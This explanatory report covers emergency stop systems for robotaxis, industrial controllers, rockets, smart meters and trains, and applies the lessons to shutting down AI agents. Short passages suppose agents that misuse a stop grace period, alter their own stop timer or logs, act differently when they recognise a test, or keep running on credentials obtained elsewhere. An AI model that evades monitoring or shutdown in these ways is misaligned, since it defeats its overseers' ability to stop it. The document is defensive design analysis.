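Waiting seemed a sensible default because a stationary car is usually safe, though whether it is safe for everyone else depends on where it stops. When a driverless car can't go on, it should reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the industry's standard to set a minimum for what counts as one. Smith says a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs in the standard's category for cars that still need a human ready to take over. Smith also noticed that some of the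 stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

### When every car needs help at once

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He blamed an "operational management failure", in which too many cars needed assistance at once, and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

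Some invented numbers show how quickly such a failure can grow. Suppose 20 remote assistants each handle one request a minute, so together they can handle 20. On a normal evening 15 requests a minute come in and hardly any car waits. Then a blackout raises the number to 25. The queue grows by

25 − 20 = 5 cars a minute.

After half an hour 150 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue waits 150 ÷ 20 = 7.5 minutes. Requests have risen by only two-thirds, but cars that had almost no wait before now wait long enough to block a junction. When requests fall back to 15 a minute, the queue takes another half hour to clear. In reality the stalled cars also hold up traffic, which may prompt further requests.

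The staffing would have looked ample on an ordinary day, when cars need help at different times and for different reasons. A blackout makes them all need help at once. Many companies let AI agents work alone but ask a person to approve risky steps, and that arrangement has the same weakness. If a shared service fails and thousands of agents pause for approval together, the approvers become the bottleneck. They may also be tempted to approve requests without reading them, though no one reported this at Waymo.

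Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and in one case spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Mayor Daniel Lurie got through to Waymo by phoning its chief executive. He asked for the cars to leave the roads immediately, and the company complied, he said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Such a call is a poor basis for an emergency plan, since an ambulance crew can't phone the chief executive directly. Meanwhile, first responders moved stalled cars themselves. The head of the city's emergency department complained at a supervisors' hearing in March 2026 that they had become "a default roadside assistance", The Voice of San Francisco reported.

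Waymo has since set up alerts for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so cars there no longer need to send a request about each light, a product manager told supervisors at the same hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should help in the next blackout, but a different emergency, such as an earthquake that damages both roads and mobile networks, could still produce a surge of requests or leave the cars unable to send them.

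### Officials who can clear an area

California has since given local officials a faster way to reach these companies. Under rules the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, partly to carry out a 2024 law, an emergency official can send a company an electronic message that closes an area to its driverless cars. The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. It must also answer first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some provisions take effect in stages.

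The official sends a closure message to the company, and only the company sends commands to the cars, over a link it already secures. The state can therefore stop cars quickly without creating a new channel that an impostor could use to steer them. An impostor could still send the company a false closure message, and two minutes leaves little time to check it. This would probably do less damage than a takeover of the cars, since the worst result is an area without taxis.

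The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the duty as issuing direction to the fleet, and a car stuck behind other stalled cars can't carry it out. A deputy fire chief said at the hearing Wang covered that, during the blackout, a firefighter had to deal in person with a Waymo car encroaching on a fire scene, inside a zone such cars were supposed to avoid. A prompt instruction is therefore necessary, but the fire crew still needs the override when a car doesn't leave.

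### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo's cars had stopped too readily in December, but in 2026 some failed to stop when they should have. Waymo paused freeway rides in May after cars drove into closed construction zones, and in June it told federal regulators of more than a dozen such cases. It changed the software and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

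The next day a Waymo car met a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. The Waymo car tried to get past. Video showed an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A traffic break relies on drivers recognising and obeying a police instruction. When the software didn't respond as a driver would, the officer had no remote command to use and blocked the car with a patrol car, at some personal risk.

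On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" by Waymo's vehicles "into active construction zones" despite earlier corrections. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The company said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

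The ban shows that the legal route can work. It removed a whole fleet from a class of road without anyone having to find or touch a car. Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's regulator has no power. But the order took effect six days after the first of the two November incidents, so it could help prevent further incursions but not stop one in progress. It also worked because Waymo is easy to find and has a lot to lose, since it gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets, where it still needs the state's permission. A regulator has no such leverage over someone running a scam agent from a rented server, who has no permit to restrict.

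Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that, by the company's own analysis, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned Sataua that the software keeps changing, so miles driven by older versions are weaker evidence of how safe the current one is. Even if the figure holds, it doesn't show whether a car will yield to an officer, because officers tried to stop the cars on very few of those miles. Regulators would need to test that separately, and could do so on a closed road with a patrol car.

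## Industrial controllers: safety calculations and plant incidents

An industrial controller is a rugged computer that reads sensors and works motors, valves and heaters. Factory engineers already test a machine's ability to stop separately from its other functions. Before a dangerous plant starts up, its engineers have to show how each hazardous part will stop and calculate how often that stop is likely to fail.

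### Three ways to stop a machine

Two international standards apply to the red emergency stop button on factory machines. ISO 13850 covers what the stop has to do, and IEC 60204-1 covers the electrical equipment that does it. An earlier edition of ISO 13850 (ISO, 2006) requires that a single human action start the stop, so nobody needs to remember a sequence in a panic. According to Leuze, a maker of industrial sensors, the stop must also apply to the entire machine unless that would create other hazards.

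IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately, so the machine comes to rest without controlled braking. Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine brakes, then cuts it. Category 2 also brakes under power but leaves the power on afterwards, for instance to hold a robot arm in position. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power can start moving again.

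Cutting the power at once is often the surest way to stop a conveyor belt, but it can leave other machines dangerous. A heavy centrifuge that needs power to brake will spin for much longer without it. A lifting magnet drops its load. A chemical reactor can overheat when its cooling pump stops, because the reaction carries on without electricity. The designer therefore has to consider what the machine will do after the power is cut. For some machines, no emergency stop would reduce the risk, and ISO excludes these from the standard.

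Engineers often compromise by giving a controlled stop a time limit. The machine gets a few seconds to brake, and then a timer cuts the power whether or not the machine has stopped.

The same choice arises with AI agents. Revoking every credential of an agent halfway through moving a company's customer records is a category 0 stop, and it may leave some records in two places and others in neither. A category 1 stop would first let the agent finish or reverse the current step. An errant agent could misuse the extra time, so the timer that ends its access has to run somewhere the agent can't alter it.

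Manufacturers protect people mainly by making machines that can't easily hurt anyone, for example because a fence keeps people away from the blade. The emergency stop button is a backup. *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a guide from the supplier Motor Control Warehouse, describes it as a "complementary protective measure" for use only in an emergency. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to the fence is never giving it access to the payment system.

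### Why the guard is a separate machine

In a chemical plant, one set of controllers runs the process and another, the safety controllers, monitors it for danger. Suppose a process controller regulates the pressure in a tank. If its pressure sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller will keep pumping. A shutdown system that used the same sensor would get the same low reading and do nothing. The safety controller therefore has its own sensor and its own valve. It does little besides close that valve when the pressure passes a limit, so its software is simple and seldom changes, which makes it easier to check.

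US launch rules apply the same idea to rockets. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), an independent source must validate tracking data from a rocket's own guidance system before officials use them to decide whether to end the flight. Otherwise, a guidance fault could send the rocket off course and also hide the error. An AI agent that writes the only log of its own actions creates the same problem for whoever has to decide whether to stop it.

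### How often a stop fails

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level. For a function that is needed no more than once a year, the level is based on the probability of failure on demand, which is the average chance that the function won't act when needed.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Failures to act |
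|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Most of the danger comes from failures that nobody notices. A shutdown valve that has seized open seems to work normally until it has to close, so engineers test it at intervals.

Suppose a shutdown channel (a sensor, a controller and a valve) develops undetected failures at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one in 114 years. Engineers test it once a year, which is every 8,760 hours, and repair whatever they find. Just after a test, the chance that the channel has failed is zero. Just before the next test, it is 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ≈ 0.0088. The emergency could come at any time in between, so the average is half of that:

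10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0044.

The channel would fail in about one emergency in 230, which corresponds to level 2.

Now add a second, identical channel, and let either of them shut the plant down alone. If the two always failed independently, both would be out of action in only about one emergency in 39,000. But a flood, a software fault or a technician who calibrates both sensors wrongly can disable the two together. Suppose such shared causes account for 10% of each channel's failures. They then occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour and contribute

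10⁻⁷ × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.00044.

The chance that both channels fail separately is

(9 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760)² ÷ 3 ≈ 0.00002,

where the division by three comes from averaging a squared chance over the year. The total is 0.00046, or roughly 0.0005, and shared causes make up about 95% of it.

The second channel cuts the failure probability to about a tenth. A third identical channel would barely help, because it would remove most of the 0.00002 but none of the 0.00044. Testing twice a year would halve the total, as would cutting the proportion of failures with a shared cause from 10% to about 5%, for instance by buying the second channel from a different maker.

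Companies can make the same mistake when they monitor AI agents. Two monitors that run on the same AI model are likely to share blind spots, so adding the second may give much less protection than a company expects. In Anthropic's monitoring test, for example, repeated runs kept missing the same attacks.

### Rockets that have to be destroyed

For decades, rockets have carried systems that let outside parties stop them in flight. At government launch ranges, a safety officer who did not work for the launch company could send a radio command to destroy a rocket heading for a town. On many newer rockets, an onboard computer makes that decision. Under the definition the FAA uses, a flight safety system may cut the engines so that the vehicle can land or abort safely, instead of destroying it.

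The US Code of Federal Regulations requires the equipment that sends the destruct command to have a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. It also forbids any single point of failure that could block a needed command or send an unwanted one. A failure probability of one in a thousand is on the border between levels 2 and 3 in the table, though the comparison is loose because a launch lasts minutes rather than a year.

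The FAA's draft circular *Reduced Reliability Flight Safety System Design, Test, and Documentation* (2025) explains when a rocket can use a less reliable flight safety system. The requirement depends on how many serious casualties are expected if the rocket fails in a given way. If that number is above 0.01, the launch company needs the highly reliable class of system. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a reliability of 0.9 is enough, and below 0.001 the company does not need a flight safety system. A similar rule would make sense for AI agents, since an agent that books meeting rooms does not need the same stop mechanism as one that can move money.

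The circular counts both missed stops and false stops as failures. It also requires a company to treat the destruct equipment's reliability as zero if the equipment can't survive the conditions in which it might be needed. Under this rule, a service for stopping agents would score zero for a network outage that disabled both the service and the agents' monitoring, however well it worked at other times.

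To support a reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence from trials alone, a company would need about 3,000 successes in a row, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Even 0.9 would take 29, so nobody establishes these figures by destroying rockets. The FAA instead accepts that a company has met the 0.9 figure if it follows the agency's guidance on designing the parts, testing them beyond the conditions they should meet, and checking the whole system before flight. This makes the figure a prediction built up from parts, which depends on the engineers having thought of everything that matters.

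On 20 April 2023, SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket yet built, lost several engines on its first full test flight and began to tumble. Its onboard system fired the destruct charges, but the rocket took about 40 more seconds to break up. It was over the sea, and nobody was hurt. SpaceX strengthened the system and tested it again before the next flight that November.

The system detected the problem and correctly fired its charges, but the rocket stayed in one piece for most of a minute. A failure rate for the electronics could not have revealed this weakness, which lay in the charges' effect on the rocket. Someone who revokes an agent's credentials also needs to check that the agent has stopped, because a success message confirms only that the credentials were revoked.

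### Triton and the plant that shut down twice

The calculations above treat failures as random. In 2017 someone used malicious software, which investigators called Triton, to attack the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down in June and again in August. Its owners took the first shutdown for a mechanical fault and called in investigators only after the second. In 2022 US prosecutors unsealed charges over the attack against an employee of a Russian government research institute.

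The attackers probably caused the shutdowns by accident. Safety controllers are designed to shut a plant down when they detect an internal fault, and the malicious software seems to have caused one. The attackers' goal is less certain. But there are easier ways to stop a plant, and control of the safety controllers is most useful for preventing a shutdown when the plant needs one. Many security specialists therefore feared that the attackers were preparing to cause an explosion or a gas release.

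Against such an attacker, the 0.0044 in the worked example is of little use, because the attacker can choose the day the channel fails and make the second channel fail on the same day. The plant had kept its safety controllers separate from its process controllers, but the attackers could still reach the safety controllers over a network. Separate controllers protect against a stuck sensor even when they share a network, but protecting against an intruder also requires closing the network route.

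The controllers' design did limit the harm, because they treated their own malfunction as a reason to stop. The attackers' error therefore halted production but killed no one. An agent could similarly halt whenever it lost contact with its monitor. It would then stop needlessly in every network outage, and an attacker could halt it just by blocking the connection, so this design suits agents whose work can wait.

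### The inverters of November 2024

Remote access to a controller carries risks besides sabotage. Solar inverters turn the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes use, and many connect to their maker's servers. In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in American homes and displayed an error message. EG4 Electronics (2024), which sells competing inverters, said references to exclusivity agreements in the messages had added to customers' confusion.

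The shutdowns seem to have been about sales territory. The American company Sol-Ark sells inverters containing Deye's hardware and software, and the disabled units were apparently Deye inverters that had reached American buyers by other routes. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a German IT journalist's account, reports that Sol-Ark denied any control over Deye's actions. Sol-Ark offered affected owners discounted replacements until the end of the year.

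Deye gave a different account, according to heise online's *Deactivated Deye and Sol-Ark inverters in the USA*. It said that only "a few inverters", all in the United States, had shown a message, and that it had not remotely controlled or affected the devices in any way. But BornCity reported that only Deye inverters without an internet connection would keep working, which suggests that the connection was involved. The two accounts could both be true if the software ran an automatic check and no employee sent a command, though the effect on an owner left without power would be the same.

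No one has reported that the inverters were doing anything dangerous, so in safety terms these were false stops. The owners had bought the machines and were running them properly. An operator can also escape this kind of stop easily. Unplugging the network cable kept an honest household's power on, and an operator who was doing something wrong could use the same method.

A few months earlier, researchers at the security company Bitdefender had found flaws in the online platforms that Deye and another company, Solarman, use to manage solar equipment. An attacker could have changed inverter settings and perhaps caused blackouts, though the companies had fixed the flaws by July 2024, according to Vumetric's *Researchers Uncover Vulnerabilities in Solarman and Deye Solar Systems* (2024). Bitdefender's *60 Hurts per Second* puts the solar power involved at 195 gigawatts, a fifth of the world's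 solar output, but this is an upper limit on what an attack could have affected, since nobody tried one.

The US communications regulator has also put foreign-produced inverters on its list of equipment it considers a security risk. According to SunSpec, a solar industry group, an inverter counts as domestic only if it is made in the United States and at least 65% of its components by cost come from there. Owners must then trust the American maker instead, because a maker with a connection to every inverter it has sold could also switch them off, as could anyone who broke into its servers.

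### An off switch in every home

Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria of Cambridge University had made a similar argument about electricity meters in their 2010 paper "Who controls the off switch?". Britain was planning to replace 47 million meters with smart meters that suppliers could turn off remotely. Their later survey, *Smart meter security*, explains that when a customer didn't pay, the supplier had to get a court order and send a team to fit a prepayment meter. With a smart meter, the supplier could switch the customer to prepayment from the office.

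Researchers objected that smart meters would put an off switch in every home that obeyed central commands. Until then, an enemy who wanted to black out a country had to attack power stations or transmission lines, which were increasingly well defended. The Register's *Smart meters pose hacker kill-switch risk, warn boffins* (2010) reported that the commands, the software updates and the cryptographic keys protecting them would offer another way in. A faulty update could do the same damage without an attack.

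Recovery would also be slow. Anderson and Fuloria thought a government would have to let any competent electrician bypass the dead meters, and that contractors might need a year or more to visit every house. They had a smaller precedent in Soweto, South Africa, where the utility had to replace 55,000 prepayment meters by hand because a fault let customers credit their own meters.

They proposed shared control, so that no single party could switch everyone off, and a local override for the switch. The later survey applies the local override to the home gateway, a device that would link appliances to the meter and the energy market. If malicious software made millions of gateways turn appliances off, households should be able to switch the gateways off and carry on without them. Attackers also have less reason to target a gateway that nobody depends on.

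The argument shows that an attack was possible and would be very damaging, but does not show how likely one was. Countries have since reached different conclusions about whether the convenience was worth the risk.

*Smart metering in the Netherlands* (Van Aubel and Poll) reports that Dutch grid operators recognised the risk of a remote-disconnect switch, including that attackers could cut off hospitals and police stations, and dropped it when the large-scale rollout began. They disabled the switch in most of the meters already installed through a software update. Some meters could not take the update, and Van Aubel and Poll could not find out how many. The operators now have to send an engineer to disconnect a home, which is slower but prevents anyone from disconnecting a million homes at once.

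Britain kept the switch in its smart meters and added protection. GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, found weaknesses that could have led to a mass outage, and developed extra safeguards when suppliers had installed about two million meters, according to IBTimes UK's *GCHQ steps in to combat hackers attempting to crash UK power grid*. To be certified under *CPA Security Characteristic Electricity Smart Metering Equipment* (2019), from GCHQ's cybersecurity arm, the NCSC, a meter must restart securely after a failure and check that messages and software updates are genuine.

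The most useful British safeguard for other kinds of machine is a limit on the number of commands. Suppliers send their commands through a central company, the DCC, and must declare in advance how many of each type of critical command they expect to send in a given period. For first-generation meters, DCC's *SEC Appendix AM* defines critical commands to include those that could affect a home's energy supply. Under Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures*, the DCC holds back any commands above the limit until the supplier has investigated and sent a digitally signed file that releases or deletes each one. If the declared limits look odd, the DCC phones a senior person at the supplier before applying them.

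Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier has three million customers, normally disconnects 50 homes a day and limits disconnections to 100 a day. An intruder who takes over the supplier's systems can then cut off only 100 homes that day instead of three million, which prevents the intruder from blacking out a country this way.

If a supplier forgot to set a limit for a critical command, the system used to allow any number of them. DCC (2023) announced that the default limit would change to zero, so that the system would hold back even the first such command. This can delay legitimate commands, because the DCC has up to 24 hours to act on a supplier's release file. The delay is harmless when the customer owes money but could be disastrous if the command were an emergency stop.

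The switch also has to be reachable. Some British meters have a poor connection, and officials have considered linking them through home broadband. A second route makes a legitimate command more likely to arrive, but attackers could use it too. ISPreview's *Energy Smart Meters May Soon Link via UK Home Broadband Connectivity* (2025) notes the worry that this could expose critical infrastructure to the public internet.

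The limit on numbers would work well for a company that can halt millions of AI agents. One employee's credentials might halt ten agents an hour, and a second person would have to approve any more. The company would also need a fast procedure for emergencies in which thousands of agents misbehave together, with stricter checks on who may start it. The local override would be less suitable because, although it protects a household from a false stop, it would let the operator of a scam agent ignore a justified one.

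### Why nobody can calculate the figure for an AI agent

The FAA's circular defines reliability as the probability that an item performs its intended function without failure for a given time under given conditions. Engineers can fill in every part of that definition for a valve. They have records of thousands of similar valves, know what temperatures and pressures the valve will be exposed to, and can count how many times it had to close.

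Nobody keeps such a count for agents, and incident databases seldom include successful stops. A measured failure rate may also soon be out of date. Valves of a given type wear in much the same way from year to year, but an agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions and tools, which its operator can change at any time.

Testing is also less informative for agents because an agent, unlike a valve, might recognise a test and stop when told, then behave differently in use. If so, even a long run of successful tests would be weak evidence of how it would respond in a real emergency. The share of failures with a common cause determined nearly the whole answer in the worked example. Nobody knows that share for agents, although most rely on the same three families of models.

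Engineers can still calculate the reliability of the parts of the stop path outside the model, such as the service that revokes credentials, because these are ordinary software and hardware. A company could run a stop drill on them every few hours, and after 3,000 successes in a row it could fairly claim a reliability of 0.999 for stops like those in the drills. But the figure would not cover an agent that had already obtained credentials from somewhere else, because that agent would keep running after the service revoked its old ones.

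## Forged and blocked stop commands: security tests and real abuse

A stop drill measures how well a stop service works when nobody is attacking it. An attacker can forge a stop command, which causes a false stop, or block a genuine one, which causes a missed stop.

People notice a forged stop at once because the machine halts. They notice a blocked stop only if they try to stop the machine during the block, and even then they may mistake it for a poor connection. A shortage of reports about blocked stops is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

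### Halting whenever contact is lost

Blocking stop commands can't keep a machine running if it halts whenever it loses contact with the people who can stop it. But every network outage then causes a false stop, as also happens with an agent that halts without its monitor.

German railways showed how disruptive this can be. Late on 23 June 2026, every train in the country stopped after a fault hit GSM-R, the mobile network that European railways use for their own communication. SC Media's *Nationwide GSM-R outage halts German trains* (2026) reported that trains could not run safely without the network, and found no evidence of a cyberattack. ABC News' *German railway says outage that halted all trains was caused by scheduled* (2026) reported the network operator's explanation that the trouble apparently began when workers swapped a component as planned. Trains started moving again after about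 two hours, but some passengers travelled through the night.

Halting was probably right for each train, since a driver without a radio can't receive a warning. But all the trains depended on the same network, so a single network failure could stop them all.

A grace period is a common compromise. If a machine waits ten minutes before halting, short faults do no harm, but an attacker who blocks the channel gains ten minutes. A ten-minute wait would not have helped in Germany, where the outage lasted much longer. An AI agent could instead do less while out of contact, for example by continuing to read and draft documents but making no payments until the connection returns.

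### False alarms on the railways

Polish trains have a "radio-stop" function that lets railway staff stop them remotely in an emergency. Over a weekend in August 2023, unauthorised signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). Police arrested two men in Białystok, and Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reported that one was a serving officer. The following Tuesday, more signals stopped 25 passenger trains, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*.

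The railway operator, PKP PLK, said that passengers had been in no danger. It also said that radio-stop was not part of rail traffic control, according to *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*. This supports the first claim because it suggests that the people sending the signals could stop trains but not direct them onto another track.

*Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*, an article in a journal for public auditors, mentions radio-stop signals from 2020 onwards, well before those of August 2023. It also describes a failure of electronic traffic control in March 2022 that took 457 trains out of service and delayed 1,328. That ordinary fault disrupted far more trains than the forged signals did in August 2023, partly because a forged signal reached only the trains within radio range.

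The Polish function had no authentication, so a train would accept the signal from anyone. Poland was already planning to replace its old railway radio with GSM-R, which checks each device before letting it connect. GSM-R makes forgery harder but also makes trains depend on the kind of network that failed in Germany.

Authentication did not prevent a similar case in Taiwan. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that a university student and radio enthusiast sent a false alarm to the high-speed railway's control centre at 11:23 pm on 5 April 2026. Staff followed their procedure and told four trains to stop. The line reopened 20 minutes later, but the trains ran 48 minutes late.

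The student had got past seven security checks, and the railway had reportedly not changed its encryption keys for 19 years, according to Domino Theory's *Taiwan High Speed Rail Breach Reveals Critical Infrastructure Vulnerabilities*. Chen Ching-yun, a former legal official at Taiwan's parliament, argued in the Taipei Times (2026) that many layers of authentication are meaningless if an outsider can reproduce the values they depend on. If all seven checks rely on the same old secrets, they share a common cause of failure, because whoever learns the secrets can pass all seven.

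The railway's stop process also included people, but they did not catch the forgery. Blaming them would be unfair, because a controller who phones around to confirm an alarm before responding will be late when the alarm is real.

Officials responded with security reviews of Taiwan's railway radio, and the transport ministry promised a report within a month, according to The Next Web. The transport safety board told legislators that nobody had notified it of the incident. A deputy minister said that only incidents meeting certain criteria go to the board. If other countries have similar rules, a forged stop that injures nobody may never appear in their safety statistics.

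### The brake link on American trains

American freight trains carry a device on the last car that reports to the locomotive by radio and can apply the rear brakes on command. On 10 July 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned in *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025) that this radio link has weak authentication (CVE-2025-1727). An attacker's commands could stop a train suddenly or "induce brake failure", which could prevent a needed stop. CISA knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

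The industry had known about the problem since at least 2005, when someone reported it to its trade group, the Association of American Railroads (AAR), according to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*. The researcher Neil Smith found it independently in 2012, and Eric Reuter presented it at a security conference in 2018. Smith says the AAR wanted proof from outside the laboratory, which was hard to supply because a realistic test could derail a train. In 2016 the AAR's head of security argued that the industry had never seen "a cyber-driven derailment" outside testing, according to the think tank FDD (2025). That is some evidence that attacks are rare, but waiting for one before fixing the flaw means accepting the risk of a derailment.

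Smith wrote on X that an attacker could shut down the entire national railway system, according to SecurityWeek. CISA's Chris Butera replied in Cybersecurity Dive that widespread attacks are difficult because an attacker would need access to the tracks, deep technical knowledge and special equipment. His argument is convincing against a national shutdown, since the attackers would need people near railway lines all over the country, but it is much less reassuring about an attack on one train.

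Replacement will be slow. The AAR chose a new radio standard in spring 2025. One of its suppliers, Ondas (2025), estimated that about 25,000 locomotives and 45,000 rear devices would need upgrades, and expected work to begin in 2026. Smith expects the new systems to be ready in 2027 at the earliest, and estimates that full replacement could take more than five years and cost more than $7 billion. Spread over 70,000 devices, that is at least $100,000 each, which seems high for a radio, so Smith may be counting much more than equipment. Siemens, which makes some of the existing devices, says no software fix is currently planned.

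Railways can't switch the link off in the meantime, because it gives the driver a second way to brake. Removing it would reduce the risk of forged stops but increase the risk that a train fails to stop when it needs to. A shared stop signal for AI agents could become as hard to fix once thousands of products relied on it, so its designers would need to include authentication from the start.

### Cranes, vehicle trackers and a drone

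Many cranes and other industrial machines have radio remote controls with an emergency stop. The security company Trend Micro (2019) tested such controls over two years. Its researchers found 17 vulnerabilities in products from seven makers, according to Dark Reading's *RF Hacking Research Exposes Danger to Construction Sites* (2019). They began with a miniature crane in the laboratory and later, with permission, moved the arm of a full-sized crane at a working construction site in Europe.

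Trend Micro's *Attacks Against Industrial Machines via Vulnerable Radio Remote Controllers* reports the most worrying result, which is that the team could switch a machine back on after its operator had given an emergency stop. An attacker can therefore defeat a genuine stop without blocking it, by forging a start command.

Trend Micro blamed decades-old radio systems whose designers had concentrated on safety at the expense of security, planning for interference and broken parts but not for an attacker. As a result, a recorded command stayed valid indefinitely, as Computer Weekly reported. Trend Micro's *Demonstrating Command Injection and E-Stop Abuse Against Industrial Radio Remote Controllers* recommends codes that change with every use, software updates for devices already in service, and open standards that outside experts can examine.

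Vehicle trackers can have similar weaknesses. Many owners fit them to recover stolen cars, and some models can cut the fuel supply. In July 2022 CISA warned that flaws in the MV720, a tracker from the Chinese maker MiCODUS, could let an attacker control the fuel cutoff. The security company BitSight, which had found the flaws, advised owners to disable the tracker until a fix was available. In June 2025 CISA issued a similar warning about trackers from another maker, SinoTrack. The warnings show that an attack was possible, but they are not evidence that anyone had stopped a car this way.

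In all these cases, the weakness was in how the machine checked its commands. A University of Texas team showed in 2012 that an attacker can also make a drone move without sending it a command, by sending it false satellite navigation signals. The US Department of Homeland Security invited the engineer Todd Humphreys and his students to a missile range in New Mexico, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012). There they sent the false signals to the university's own helicopter drone from half a mile away. *Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, reports that the drone's receiver registered a climb that wasn't happening, and the drone descended to correct it.

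The drone was following genuine instructions, so authenticating the commands would not have helped. Humphreys (2012), in *Taking It to the House*, told Congress that the weakness had serious implications for civilian drones. Encrypted navigation signals would protect them but be expensive, according to The Alcalde's *UT Professor Warns Congress About Drone Hacking* (2012). Humphreys said in The Daily Texan's *UT professor's UAV hacking brings him before Congress* (2012) that cheaper measures could make an attack much harder, though they were "not foolproof".

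AI agents have the same weakness because they act on web pages, emails and files that other people write. An agent built to halt when it reads about an emergency will also halt when the report is false. Some researchers have tried to stop agents using only text.

### How false stops add up in a large fleet

Stop systems also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Suppose a company runs 100,000 machines, and its system wrongly halts one in every 10,000 machine-days. For a single machine this means one false stop in about 27 years, which sounds excellent. The fleet has

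100,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10 false stops a day,

or about 300 a month. If one machine a month really needs stopping, there are 300 false stops for each real need. To bring the ratio down to one to one, the company would have to cut the error rate to one in 3 million machine-days.

A ratio of 300 false stops to one justified stop can be acceptable. If each false stop costs $50 in lost work, the company loses $15,000 a month, which is worthwhile if the justified stop prevents a disaster. The same ratio is too high if the machines do urgent work and rarely cause serious harm.

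The effect of false stops on staff is harder to measure. Someone who has restarted 300 healthy machines in a month may restart the next one without checking it, and that machine may be one that needed to stay off.

The calculation also assumes that false stops happen one at a time. A single forged command that reached the whole fleet would cause 100,000 false stops at once, as many as ordinary errors would cause in 27 years. A low error rate in daily use is therefore little reassurance to a company whose stop service can reach every machine it runs.

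### What the remedies cost in an emergency

Engineers have well-known defences against forged commands. Most of them also make it harder for a genuine command to get through.

A signed command carries a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that the machine can check. The machine would therefore reject an imitation sent by someone without the key. In an emergency, however, it will also reject a genuine command if the key has expired or the sender has the wrong one. Replacing keys regularly, as Taiwan's railway reportedly failed to do, creates more opportunities for such mistakes.

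Requiring signatures on stop commands is a particular problem for outside parties. A hospital under attack from a stranger's AI agent has no key that the agent would accept, and giving keys to every possible victim would make theft almost certain. The hospital would have to ask a party that already holds a key, such as the agent's host, to send the command. California's emergency officials similarly message a robotaxi company instead of its cars.

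A signature doesn't prevent someone from recording a genuine command and sending it again later, so the machine also needs proof that the command is fresh. The sender can include the time or a running count, or the machine can send out a random number that the command must contain. But a machine with a wrong clock may reject a genuine stop command as too old, and the random number requires a working two-way connection, which may not exist in an emergency.

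Designers can reduce this drawback by checking start commands more strictly than stop commands. Resending an old start command can undo a justified stop, as on the cranes Trend Micro tested, whereas a resent stop command causes a nuisance. Lenient checks on stops suit a machine that can halt harmlessly at any moment, but would be much less suitable for a train in a tunnel.

Approval by two parties protects against a stolen password and a rash employee, but the second person may be asleep. How much this matters depends on how many people are able to approve. Suppose each approver has a 90% chance of answering within five minutes, and a thief has a 1% chance of obtaining each approver's credentials in a given year. If all these events are independent, the results are:

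| Who must approve | Chance of approval within five minutes | Chance that a thief could approve a stop |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 90% | 1% |
| Both of two named people | 81% | 0.01% |
| Any two of five people | 99.95% | 0.1% |

Letting any two of five approvers authorize a stop is both faster and safer than relying on one named person. Requiring both of two approvers protects even better against stolen credentials, but it fails in almost 20% of emergencies. These comparisons assume that approvers are independent, which real ones are not. A network outage can make all five unreachable, and an intruder in the company's login system may obtain all five sets of credentials.

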